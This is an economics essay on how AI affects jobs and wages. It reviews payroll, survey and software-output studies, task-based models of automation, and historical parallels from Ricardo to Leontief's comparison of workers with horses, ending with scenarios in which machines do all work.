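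These results are compatible with Yale's. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed group grew by 4 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for the whole sample. If that group began with 20 per cent of all jobs, its share would have fallen only to 19.6 per cent, a change that a study of the national mix of occupations could easily miss.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also examined how people use AI in each occupation, with data from Anthropic that separate requests for its Claude models to do a task from requests for help with one. In occupations where having Claude do the task was one standard deviation more common, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew by about 10 percentage points less. The difference was about 4 points for people aged 26 to 30 and less than 1 point for those over 40. Where people used Claude more for help, employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster. A general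 slowdown in office hiring would not obviously produce this pattern, so the pattern is some of the better evidence that AI played a part.

### Other explanations

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, so more expensive borrowing could have caused the slowdown in hiring. Other critics blame remote work, which makes it harder to train beginners. To test these ideas, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with growth in the least exposed fifth, and adjusted for other differences between the occupations.

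| Adjusted for | Gap (percentage points) | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 | ±7 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | ±8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 | ±9 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 | ±10 |
| All three | 8.0 | ±11 |

Accounting for interest rates changes the result almost not at all, partly because the occupations that rates affect most, such as construction, have little exposure to AI. However, the measure of sensitivity to interest rates is based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may understate the effect of the 2022 increases on office work. Excluding technology firms or computer occupations also changes the result very little.

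Education matters much more. Adjusting for it halves the gap, and the margin of error then includes zero. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates, such as the pandemic disrupting their schooling. But AI is good at the kind of written knowledge that universities teach, so it may affect these jobs because they rely on that knowledge. In that case, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the economists want to measure. They can't tell from the data which explanation is right.

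The decline also doesn't line up neatly with ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Early in the pandemic, youth employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, and it has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic boom. The other 17 came after November 2022 and took employment in the exposed occupations well below its old relative level. A return to normal would not explain this further fall, but a longer-term decline in these jobs might.

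A more serious doubt is whether the gap is this large at firms that don't use ADP. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points, which is within the margin of error, in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. ADP's clients are larger than average, and the study covers only firms that stayed with ADP throughout. In their summary of the paper, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the three economists attribute part of the discrepancy to recent changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. They also acknowledge that the estimates emphasised in earlier versions of the study, which adjust for changes in each firm's overall hiring, have become more sensitive to the choice of method.

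Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the same problem in the monthly household survey that produces the US unemployment rate. They found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, compared either with earlier summers or with older graduates and young people without degrees. The rate was almost two percentage points higher when they included people who wanted a job but had stopped looking, but it still showed no significant rise. This is good evidence against a surge in graduate unemployment. It is less useful for judging who is getting into exposed occupations, because a graduate who wanted to write software and now works in a shop counts as employed.

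### Comparing workers who use AI with those who don't

Exposure measures what AI could do in a job, but does not show whether a particular employer uses it. To find out who was using it, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in Denmark in late 2024. The survey covered eleven highly exposed occupations, such as accountants, journalists and software developers. They linked the answers to official records of each person's pay, hours and occupation, and compared how users and non-users of chatbots had fared since ChatGPT appeared.

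On average, using a chatbot had no detectable effect on earnings or recorded hours, and the estimates are precise enough to rule out effects larger than 2 per cent. This was true even of people who used chatbots daily. Rigid institutions are unlikely to explain the result, since Danish employers can hire and dismiss people cheaply, and most workers in these occupations negotiate their pay every year.

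Chatbots did change people's work. About 17 per cent of users whose employers promoted chatbots had taken on new tasks because of AI, such as checking its output, compared with about 8 per cent of users whose employers did not. Users were also more likely than non-users to have changed occupation. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for users who switched than for other workers, but too few switched to raise the average.

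In Denmark, as in the American payroll data, young people's employment declined in occupations exposed to AI. But the decline was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that didn't, and the workplaces that did hired and dismissed people at much the same rates as before. This is the strongest evidence that AI did not cause the decline, at least in its first two years.

The study has three weaknesses. First, about 40 per cent of workers had used chatbots for their job even at workplaces that did nothing to promote them, so the study compares more AI use with less. Second, it misses anything that affects all firms equally. If employers everywhere put off hiring beginners because they expected AI to improve, adopters and non-adopters would look the same. Third, the records stop in December 2024, before AI agents came into wide use.

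### How a trade can close without layoffs

If AI did cause some of the fall in hiring, the pattern resembles Victorian bootmaking, where established men mostly kept their jobs and the old craft shrank because young men stopped entering it. This kind of adjustment barely affects unemployment. In an occupation with 100,000 workers spread evenly between the ages of 22 and 61, 2,500 retire each year and employers hire 2,500 people aged 22. If employers cut hiring to 2,000 a year, then after four years there are 8,000 workers aged 22 to 25 instead of 10,000, a fall of 20 per cent. The whole occupation has shrunk by only 2 per cent, and nobody has lost a job. If the 2,000 people they didn't hire find other work, the unemployment rate doesn't change.

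Those people may still be worse off, because they may earn or learn less in the job they take than in the one they wanted. In the ADP data, young people's gains in less exposed occupations made up for most of their losses in exposed ones, and their total employment was about 2 per cent lower than in November 2022. The number of older workers grew over the same period.

The resemblance to bootmaking is limited, because two-thirds of the artisan jobs in that trade eventually disappeared, while total employment in the American occupations most exposed to AI is still growing. Employers may have paused entry-level hiring without intending to shrink these occupations. A long pause would still be a problem, because fewer beginners would gain the experience needed for senior roles. According to EconoTimes, Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, has asked where senior people would come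 from if junior roles disappeared.

Enrolment in computing degrees has recently fallen in the United States, which suggests that students are already avoiding one field exposed to AI. They are acting on their expectations about jobs, which may be wrong or may simply follow the news. Visa policy also affects enrolment in graduate programmes, which depend heavily on foreign students. Most of the missing undergraduates would not have entered the labour market for several years, so they cannot explain the fall in young people's employment since 2022. But they will make later figures harder to interpret, because a fall in the number of young programmers by 2030 could mean either that employers wanted fewer of them or that fewer people had trained.

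### More code, but how much more software?

Programming offers the best evidence on output, because software companies record nearly every change to their code. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed changes that colleagues check before adding them to a program). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

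Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, so the company reached its target. To estimate how much of the increase AI caused, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to other developers in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. The rest of the increase came from changes that affected everyone, and some of these, such as automated reviews, may also have involved AI. The estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, and because two alternative methods gave smaller effects.

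The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. But each reviewer had to handle twice as many changes, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The company did not have to undo more changes than before, though some faults may take longer to appear.

Output per developer doubled without any sign that the company needed fewer developers. The total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, which implies that about 50% more people were submitting code. Some of the additional people may have been managers who had written little code before. The company is a favourable case because it was growing, sells AI products and placed no limit on spending on AI tools.

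*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, because many people who seem not to use AI may be using it privately.

| Measure of output | Increase with all AI tools (%) |
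|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of code changes) | 180 |
| Projects worked on | 50 |
| Releases of finished software | 30 |

Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because people still have to review the code, combine it and decide when it is ready. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows, so extra code is a poor replacement for human effort. As an illustration, suppose finished software depends equally on code, *c*, and human checking, *h*. With an elasticity of 0.25,

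output = 1 / ∛(½/*c*³ + ½/*h*³)

Code and checking both start at 1, so output is 1. If code rises 2.8-fold, as commits did, and checking stays the same, output rises by 24 per cent. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise output by only 26 per cent. On this account, output can grow much further only if people do more checking or AI takes over the checking.

People may also not want the extra software. Demirer and colleagues examined four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, and found that the number of new apps had risen in most since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them. The marketplaces also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which could account for much of the benefit.

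These studies cover only programming, the occupation in which AI is most advanced. They measure how much programmers produce, which does not determine how many programmers employers will want.

### Who is getting the gains?

Higher output has not yet clearly changed the pay of people who work with AI. The Danish study found no average effect on pay, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed occupations. Base pay leaves out bonuses and company shares, which are largest in some of the most exposed jobs, so the American data might not show a rise or fall in total pay.

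Since about 1970, employees' pay has gradually fallen as a share of US gross domestic income, which is all the income that production in the country generates.

This share is a poor measure of what AI has done, so a further fall now would not be enough to show that another Engels' pause has begun. Its decline began long before chatbots. It also excludes the earnings of self-employed people, which Allen added back for nineteenth-century Britain. And gross domestic income includes an allowance for equipment wearing out. If employees receive 50 out of a total of 100, and companies then buy computer chips that add 1 a year to both that allowance and the total, the employees' share falls to 49.5 per cent, although nobody's pay has fallen and profits after wear and tear are the same. A boom in data centres could therefore lower the share even if AI had replaced no workers.

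## Which old mechanisms work when AI does part of the work?

As long as some tasks still need people, AI can both displace workers and raise demand for them, as nineteenth-century machines did. Full substitution, where no such tasks remain, is a different problem. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) sets out a widely used model for weighing the gains against the losses.

### The task model

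Making a shirt involves designing, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting and selling. In the model, either people or capital, which includes software, can do each task. Automation moves some tasks from people to capital (the displacement effect). It also lowers costs and raises output, which increases demand for people in the remaining tasks (the productivity effect). People may also gain work from new tasks in which they have an advantage over machines.

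In the simplest version, each task accounts for a fixed share of spending, so labour's share of income equals its share of tasks:

wage = labour's share of tasks × output per worker

Suppose output per worker is £100 and people do 60 per cent of the tasks. The wage is £60. If automation cuts labour's share of tasks to 50 per cent, output per worker must rise by 20 per cent, to £120, for the wage to stay at £60. If output rises by only 10 per cent, the wage falls to £55. New tasks that raised labour's share to 55 per cent would then lift the wage to £60.50.

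If machines take over a tenth of all tasks and do them at 1/*c* of the cost of using people, output per worker rises by a factor of about *c* to the power 0.1, holding total capital fixed.

| Machine's cost compared with a worker's | Output per worker (£) | Wage (£) |
|---|---|---|
| Four-fifths | 102 | 51 |
| Half | 107 | 54 |
| A sixth | 120 | 60 |
| A hundredth | 158 | 79 |

Workers therefore have more to fear from a mediocre machine than from a brilliant one. Acemoglu and Restrepo call mediocre machines "so-so technologies" and give automated customer service as an example. It replaces people but often works poorly, so it probably adds little to output.

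Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that displacement reduced demand for American labour by 0.48 per cent a year between 1947 and 1987, while new tasks raised it by 0.47 per cent. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement reduced demand by 0.70 per cent a year and new tasks raised it by only 0.35 per cent. Growth in total pay per head of population fell from 2.5 per cent a year in the first period to 1.33 per cent in the second, although slower productivity growth explains much of the decline. Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred the changes in tasks from each industry's labour share rather than observing them directly, so if firms used market power to hold down pay, this method would count the result as automation.

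A falling labour share need not mean falling wages. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) reports that the American labour share fell from 67.8 to 58.4 per cent between 1987 and 2019. A 16 per cent rise in output per worker would have been enough to keep wages from falling, and would take about ten years at the growth rate Acemoglu and Restrepo measured. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) describes an economy in which AI raises wages while labour's share falls, because output grows faster than pay.

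Autor and Kausik go further and estimate that the falling labour share itself produced about 16 per cent of American wage growth between 1954 and 2019. This estimate is fragile because it depends on the units they use to measure capital. In the simplest form of their formula, a 1 per cent rise in a labour share of 0.6 changes wages by 1 − 0.6 ln *k* per cent, where *k* is capital per hour of work. If capital is measured in dollars and *k* is 200, wages fall by 2.2 per cent. If the same capital is measured in thousands of dollars, *k* is 0.2 and wages rise by 2 per cent.

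### Cheaper output and other spending

The cotton industry added jobs as it mechanised because most people had few clothes and wanted more. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) reports that output per worker in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold in the nineteenth century, while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold. The industry therefore needed more than three times as much labour, though part of the extra demand came from population growth.

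Bessen explains why this did not last. People will pay a lot for their first set of clothes but will buy cotton curtains only if cloth is cheap. While cloth is expensive, each fall in price makes many new uses worthwhile. Once people have most of what they want, further price cuts increase sales very little. American mills weaving cotton and synthetic cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Imports caused some of the later losses.

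AI is entering trades at every stage of this cycle. Many people go without legal advice or private tuition because they cannot afford it, so lower prices could bring in many new customers. But a small firm needs only one set of accounts a year, however cheap accounting becomes. Demirer and colleagues found that new apps had multiplied without any rise in their total use, which suggests that demand for software is limited too. Nobody has measured how strongly demand responds to price in enough of these trades to say whether AI will add jobs to most of them.

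If customers don't buy more of the cheaper product, they can spend the savings on something else. This helps workers as a whole only if making those other goods takes enough labour. The United States met this condition when horse-drawn reapers spread. Between about 1850 and 1870, labour's share of farm income fell from 33 to 17 per cent. But production was moving into industry, where labour's share was 47 per cent in 1850 and 55 per cent by 1890. When £100 of output moved from farms to factories, the workers' share rose from £17 to about £50.

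The move from manufacturing to services after 1987 gave no such boost, because the two sectors had similar labour shares. AI may weaken the mechanism further by reducing the labour needed in many services at once. Money people save on legal fees still supports plenty of jobs if they spend it on restaurants or home care, but fewer if they spend it on another service that AI mostly provides.

### Investment and machine-building

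Reinvestment is more dependable. If Allen is right, British wages rose once investment had caught up with the new technology. In the task model, better equipment for tasks that machines already do displaces nobody and increases demand for people in the remaining tasks. This works for AI as well as for steam engines, if some of the new capital goes into such equipment. Investment that automates more tasks also displaces workers, so a boom in spending on chips could raise or lower wages.

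Building the machines is a weaker source of work than it was. Workers had to build power looms one at a time, but a company that has trained an AI model can copy it almost for free, although each user still needs computing power. Data centres and chip factories employ builders and engineers, but their work lasts only while customers keep ordering more, as Marx argued about the mechanics who built machines. AI can also do part of the design and programming of later AI models.

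### How long does a new task stay human?

Nineteenth-century machines helped create jobs they could not do. A steam engine could pull a train, but people had to work the signals and sell tickets. Acemoglu and Restrepo list engineers, repairmen, conductors and managers among the new occupations. They also find that about half of American employment growth between 1980 and 2015 was in occupations where job titles or tasks had changed. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) cites research showing that most Americans now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

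David Autor, an economist at MIT, has made the strongest case that new work will keep people valuable. In *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) argue that new work not only adds jobs but also pays a premium, because it requires expertise that few people have yet. They think this helps to explain why labour's share of income has historically held up. In an example from the MIT Stone Center's summary of the research, building factories during the Second World War seems to have helped local workers move into better-paid, more specialised jobs.

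The premium depends on expertise staying scarce. A power loom could not do the new job of railway clerk, but AI might learn a new speciality before many people have mastered it. Schneider and Vipond describe this as the central argument of those who expect permanent technological unemployment. They also cite research by Autor and others which found that many new jobs of recent decades were badly paid and insecure, so new work does not always bring a premium.

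The task model shows why it matters how long people do a task before a machine takes it over. Suppose that each year new tasks replace the oldest 1 per cent of all tasks, and that people do each task for *T* years before a machine does it. In the long run people do *T* per cent of all tasks. If *T* is 60 years, labour's share of income is 60 per cent. If AI cuts *T* to 20 years, the share falls to 20 per cent, and output per worker must triple to keep the wage the same. With *T* at 20 years, new tasks would have to arrive three times as fast to keep the share at 60 per cent.

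There is little evidence yet on *T*. Humlum and Vestergaard found Danish workers taking on new tasks, such as checking what chatbots had written. But He and colleagues studied a software company where automated reviews were already doing some of the checking.

Employers' choices could affect how many new tasks appear. In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) argue that AI could extend people's judgement and help them learn skills faster, but that firms and developers have too little incentive to build it for those purposes. MIT Sloan reports that much corporate use of AI aims to do existing tasks faster, more cheaply or with fewer people. The economist Joshua Gans is sceptical of the whole category and complains in *wtf is pro worker ai* that the three economists never make clear what "pro-worker" AI is. The term is hard to define because a tool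 that lets nurses do some of a doctor's work could raise nurses' pay and lower doctors'.

### Another trade, or lower pay

Cotton spinning mechanised about a generation before weaving, so for a time some displaced spinners could become weavers. AI may enter a trade and the one its displaced workers would move to in the same year. Suppose there are ten trades with 100 workers each. If one trade sheds half its workers, the other nine can absorb all 50 by growing by less than 6 per cent. If five trades shed half their workers at once, the other five have to grow by half to absorb all 250.

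So far, workers can move into other trades, as young Americans' gains in jobs less exposed to AI show. Much of the work open to them is physical or personal, which today's AI mostly can't do. But an accountant who loses her job and becomes a care worker may take a large pay cut.

AI may also make it easier to change trades. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* cites a field study in which an AI assistant made workers 15 per cent more productive on average, with the largest gains among the less experienced. This helps newcomers, but people already in the trade may lose out, as handloom weavers did.

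Workers can also keep their jobs by accepting lower pay. This worked for handloom weavers for a time because early power looms had only a modest advantage over them. It works less well against software that keeps getting cheaper. If the cost of an AI system halves every year, someone who takes a 50 per cent pay cut to match it is too expensive again a year later. Workers can compete best with machines that are only slightly cheaper than they are, but those machines add least to output. Neither the Danish records nor the American payrolls clearly show lower pay for people in jobs exposed to AI, so wages do not yet seem to be adjusting this way.

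### What happens to the last 10 per cent?

Some economists counter that the tasks people still do become more valuable when the other tasks become cheap. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested that if AI did 90 per cent of a job, people would spend their time on the other 10 per cent. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents and has more time for strategy and clients.

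If lawyers spend the whole day on that 10 per cent, each can handle ten times as many cases. The profession then keeps all its jobs only if clients bring ten times as many cases. If fees fall in proportion, that requires a price elasticity of demand of at least one, as in McCulloch's cotton example.

Better work, like lower fees, could attract clients. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, analyse jobs in which one badly done task spoils the whole result. When a machine takes over some tasks, a worker can concentrate on the rest and do them better, so labour income can rise. They conclude that the usual measures of exposure, which add up a job's tasks one by one, overstate displacement in these jobs.

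Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. If a factor of production accounts for a share *s* of national income and its tasks become unlimited and free, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − *s*)) to the power *σ* / (1 − *σ*)

where *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of the American economy. With *σ* at 0.5, perfect software automation would add only about 2 per cent to output, because people would still need everything else. Jones and Tonetti prefer a value of 0.3. At that value, perfect automation of all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise output by less than a fifth.

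They also find that if people always have to do some of the tasks, capital's share of income eventually falls to zero. Machines become so plentiful that they earn almost nothing, and nearly all income goes to the people doing the tasks that remain scarce. This is the most favourable result for workers in the debate. It depends on tasks being hard to substitute for one another and on machines never becoming able to do the last few tasks.

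The displaced workers also need other work, and they may crowd into the scarce tasks. Extending the formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose cognitive workers, physical workers and capital each receive a third of national income, the two groups of workers are equal in number, and AI does all cognitive work at no cost. The table uses Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3.

| | Output | Total pay | Pay per employed worker (before = 100) |
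|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 67 | 100 |
| Cognitive workers find no other work | 119 | 59 | 178 |
| They all move to physical work | 148 | 25 | 37 |
| They move, and capital doubles | 238 | 119 | 178 |

If no cognitive workers move into physical work, physical workers earn 78 per cent more and cognitive workers earn nothing. If they all move but the capital used alongside physical work stays the same, pay falls by almost two-thirds. Doubling that capital gives everyone the 78 per cent gain.

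These are extreme cases, since employers would replace some machines with people once labour became that cheap. With an elasticity of 0.5, the third row would show no change in pay. But the bottleneck argument depends on reinvestment, and Britain's experience before 1830 suggests that capital can take decades to catch up. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reaches a related result in a model where machines keep improving as they gather data. When tasks are poor substitutes for one another, better machines make workers more productive, but labour crowds into fewer tasks. In the long run the two effects cancel out exactly and wages stop growing.

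A bottleneck may protect some workers but not their colleagues. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026), a senior job can survive automation while the junior job of doing the automated task disappears. This would fit the weak hiring of young people in occupations exposed to AI, although that weakness could have other causes. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, adds that firms have the most reason to pay for AI when it can do a whole job, so people whose jobs consist of only a few tasks are most at risk.

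### Bargaining power and monitoring

Workers can produce more without being able to claim a share of the gains, as in the cotton mills before 1850. Most workers in rich countries now have protections the mill workers lacked, including the vote and secure union rights. AI could still weaken their bargaining position by helping employers replace them or monitor them more closely.

Both threats matter most to people who earn more than they could elsewhere. Acemoglu told Dizikes (2026), in *Study: Firms often use automation to control certain workers' wages*, that higher wages make automation more attractive to firms. His research found that American firms since 1980 have often automated the jobs of employees who earned such a premium. Suppose someone earns $30 an hour but could get only $24 elsewhere, and a machine can do the job for $28. If the firm installs the machine, it saves $2 an hour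 and the worker loses $6. Output gains little, because the machine costs more than the worker could earn in another job.

Monitoring can remove a wage premium without replacing any workers. An employer who can't see how hard people work may pay them extra so that they have something to lose if a manager catches them slacking. When software records every call or keystroke, the employer has less reason to pay extra. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that cheaper monitoring has already encouraged firms to watch employees more closely and drive them harder, and that AI could take this further. They compare this closer monitoring to weavers' loss of independence when they entered the mills.

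There is less evidence on AI itself. Gans cites 2025 research by Wei Jiang and colleagues, *AI and the Extended Workday*, to argue that AI can lengthen working days as well as shorten them. He notes that payroll records miss this, since two jobs with the same pay and paid hours can differ in how long and how hard people actually work. If AI made people work harder for the same salary, the studies of pay and employment would show no change. But people may also work more because they enjoy the tasks AI leaves them, so longer days alone do not show that employers have gained power. A better test would compare similar workplaces before and after they introduced AI monitoring, and record effort, injuries and turnover as well as pay.

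### The mechanisms compared

The verdicts compare each mechanism with how it worked in the nineteenth century and assume that some tasks still need people.

| Mechanism | Condition for helping workers | AI so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper output | Sales grow faster than output per worker | Likely in some trades; more new apps, but no more use of them | Unknown |
| Spending on other goods | Those goods need plenty of labour | AI is reducing the labour needed in many services | Weaker |
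| Reinvestment | Capital grows faster than machines take over tasks | Investment is large, but some of it extends automation | Holds, perhaps slowly |
| Building the machines | Each machine takes much labour to build | Firms can copy software almost for free | Weaker |
| New tasks | People keep the tasks for a long time | New tasks exist, but AI already does some of the checking | Unknown |
| Moving between trades | Other trades have room | Still possible, but AI is entering many trades at once | Weaker |
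| Lower wages | The machine is only slightly cheaper | Software keeps getting cheaper; no clear fall in pay yet | Weaker |
| Bottleneck tasks | Displaced workers do not crowd in faster than capital grows | Senior workers have fared better than beginners | Holds for some workers |
| Bargaining power | Workers can claim part of the gain | More rights than in 1820, but closer monitoring | Unknown |

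## What would happen to wages if machines could do all the work?

On 30 June 1821, near the end of his argument with McCulloch, Ricardo wrote that if machinery could do all the work that labour did, there would be no demand for labour. Only a capitalist who could buy or hire a machine would be "entitled to consume any thing". Neither man expected to see such a machine.

Ricardo did not think any real machine could do all the work. In 1817 he had told Barton that no machine entirely replaces human labour. In the chapter he published weeks before the letter, he repeated that machinery "cannot be worked without the assistance of men", who also have to make it. He relied on this point when he argued against discouraging the use of machines, because it meant that capital kept in Britain would always employ somebody. AI that could do all human work could also build and run the machines, so his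 assurance would no longer hold.

Twelve days before that letter, Ricardo had sent McCulloch a much more cheerful one. He thought that if "Almighty power" gave us ready-made steam engines that could work without human labour, the gift would injure no class. The two letters are consistent if they assume different owners of the machines. Everyone would share in a gift to all, but in the later letter only capitalists have machines, and nobody else has anything to sell.

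### Workers and horses

Ricardo came closest to discussing full substitution in print with an example about horses. A farmer who employs a hundred men finds that the food for fifty of them could support horses instead, which would yield him more produce. Total output may rise, whereas it fell in Ricardo's machine example, but the fifty men still lose unless the farmer becomes rich enough to employ them as well as the horses. Ricardo thought they could not go back to farm work, though they might find work in manufacturing or as servants.

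Senior gave a similar example with more figures. Twenty men grow enough food for twenty-six, and the extra six make things for the farmer. Five horses eat as much as eight men and do the work of ten. If they replace ten men, the farm still feeds twenty-six, but the horses eat eight men's share. That leaves enough for eighteen people, ten on the farm and eight working for the farmer. He has two more people serving him than before, while the fund for labourers has fallen from twenty-six to eighteen. (Senior wrote that the horses replace eight men, but his totals work only if they replace ten.)

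Horses harm the men in two ways, by doing their work and by eating their food. A steam engine does only the first.

Senior, who thought such changes were under way in Ireland, described 500 acres where fifty families grow little more than their own food. The landlord turns the land into a single farm, where ten families and ten horses produce enough for only thirty families. Output falls by 40 per cent, but he now collects a substantial rent. Senior explained that landlords had not done this sooner because, in more violent times, a landowner's rank and safety depended on how many followers he had. Cameron of Lochiel, a Highland chief whose rents came to no more than £500 a year, took 800 of his tenants into the rebellion of 1745. When wealth became the main source of influence, landowners preferred rent to followers.

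The Nobel Prize-winning economist Wassily Leontief later compared workers to horses. The American population of horses and mules grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as railways spread, according to an article by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee excerpted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* reports that after the internal combustion engine arrived, the number of horses fell by 85 per cent by 1960. The earlier growth alongside new machines had not shown what would happen once a machine could do nearly everything a horse did.

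In a 1982 passage quoted by Conversable Economist (2016), Leontief predicted that human labour would cease to be the principal factor of production because computers were taking over mental work. He developed a comparison between workers and farm horses in a chapter for the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), which Fabius Maximus (2015) reproduces. He argued that workers can delay their replacement by accepting lower wages, just as a farmer could have delayed buying a tractor by feeding his horses less oats. The delay is limited because tractors keep improving and rations can be cut only so far.

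Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, also warned that rising output per worker is poor evidence that employers need workers. As tractors replaced horses, the harvest divided by the number of horses rose steadily, so horses seemed most productive just before farmers stopped using them.

His timing was wrong. American unemployment rose from one business cycle to the next until it passed 10 per cent in 1982, but that trend then ended. The computers of the time could do only a small part of what people did, so they could not yet replace workers as tractors had replaced horses.

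Leontief also recognised where the comparison fails, writing that "human beings are not horses" because they can reason and vote. He joked that if 20 million unemployed horses had been able to vote, Congress would have paid to put them out to pasture. Unlike horses, people can also own the machines that replace them.

Workers also buy things, but their spending cannot be what keeps their wages up, because it comes from wages, property or transfers. If wages disappeared, the owners of the machines could use them to make things for themselves or to build more machines.

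### When the last tasks go

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) extends the task model to the point where people have no tasks of their own left. Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines can do harder ones each year. People can keep some tasks forever if there is always a harder one. But the human brain has finite computing power, so there may be a hardest task that people can do.

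New kinds of work would not help in that case. Korinek and Suh divide jobs into basic mental operations and argue that new jobs only combine these in new ways. For instance, writing instructions for an AI system means deciding what you want, drafting a request, reading the answer and judging it. People did all of these things long before AI. A machine that can already do each operation could do the new job as soon as it appeared.

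One of their examples has ten machines for every worker, and each machine does as much as a person in any task it can do at all. Tasks are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of 0.2. If machines can do a proportion *p* of tasks and there are *K* machines per worker, then

output per worker = 1 / (*p*⁵/*K*⁴ + (1 − *p*)⁵)^¼

This holds until *p* reaches *K*/(*K* + 1). Beyond that point, output per worker is *K* + 1 and the wage is 1. The table multiplies everything by 100 and adds cases with more machines.

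| Machines per worker | Tasks machines can do (%) | Output per worker | Wage | Labour share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 50 | 238 | 238 | 100 |
| 10 | 82 | 816 | 682 | 84 |
| 10 | 90 | 1,097 | 159 | 14 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,100 | 100 | 9 |
| 99 | 90 | 1,778 | 1,777 | 100 |
| 99 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 1 |
| 999 | 100 | 100,000 | 100 | 0.1 |

With ten machines per worker, automation at first raises the wage to nearly seven times its original level, because machines take over other tasks and people can concentrate on those that only they can do. The wage then falls by about 85 per cent from that peak, with most of the fall coming before machines can do 90 per cent of tasks. Once machines can do 91 per cent, not everyone is needed for the rest. Some people have to do work that machines can also do, and competition brings everyone's pay down to the cost of hiring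 a machine.

More capital can prevent this as long as some tasks still need people. When machines can do 90 per cent of tasks, raising their number from 10 to 99 per worker lifts the wage from 159 to 1,777. This is an extreme version of Allen's explanation for the rise in British wages after 1840. But once machines can also do the remaining 10 per cent, the wage is 100 no matter how many machines there are.

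Labour's share of income can fall while the wage rises or stays the same. As machines go from doing half of all tasks to 82 per cent, the share falls but the wage almost triples. Both collapse over the next few steps of automation. Once machines can do all the work, adding more of them cuts the share from 9 per cent to 0.1 per cent but leaves the wage unchanged.

Korinek and Suh also simulate four paths over time, with less extreme assumptions. In a "business as usual" path, machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, and wages and output both grow at about 2 per cent. If machines can do everything within twenty years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the twenty years are up. If it takes five years, they collapse after about three. In the fourth, a burst of automation lowers wages, but people keep some tasks, and wages start to grow again in about the ninth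 year, once enough capital has built up.

Under their parameters, full substitution would leave the wage about 64 per cent below its starting level, while output grew by 18 per cent a year. That growth rate depends on their assumption that a unit of capital yields half its value every year. The finding that the wage would fall while output grew is more reliable than the figures.

In these simulations, all workers are alike. When Korinek and Suh let skills differ, the few people who can do the hardest tasks earn more and more, while a growing majority earn only what it would cost to have a machine do their work. Average pay could therefore look healthy until quite late in the process of automation.

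### What is a person's work worth?

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about the labour share but a more optimistic one about wages. It assumes that AI can do any kind of work given enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. People would still earn something, because their work would free computing power for other uses. If a machine needs a thousandth of a data centre to do someone's job, a person who does that job frees that thousandth, and her wage equals the value of what it can produce elsewhere.

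Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which does not. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck, while live entertainment may be supplementary. Machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, though people may work beside them. Some supplementary jobs may still be done only by people, but their pay in those jobs cannot exceed the cost of the computing that would replace them.

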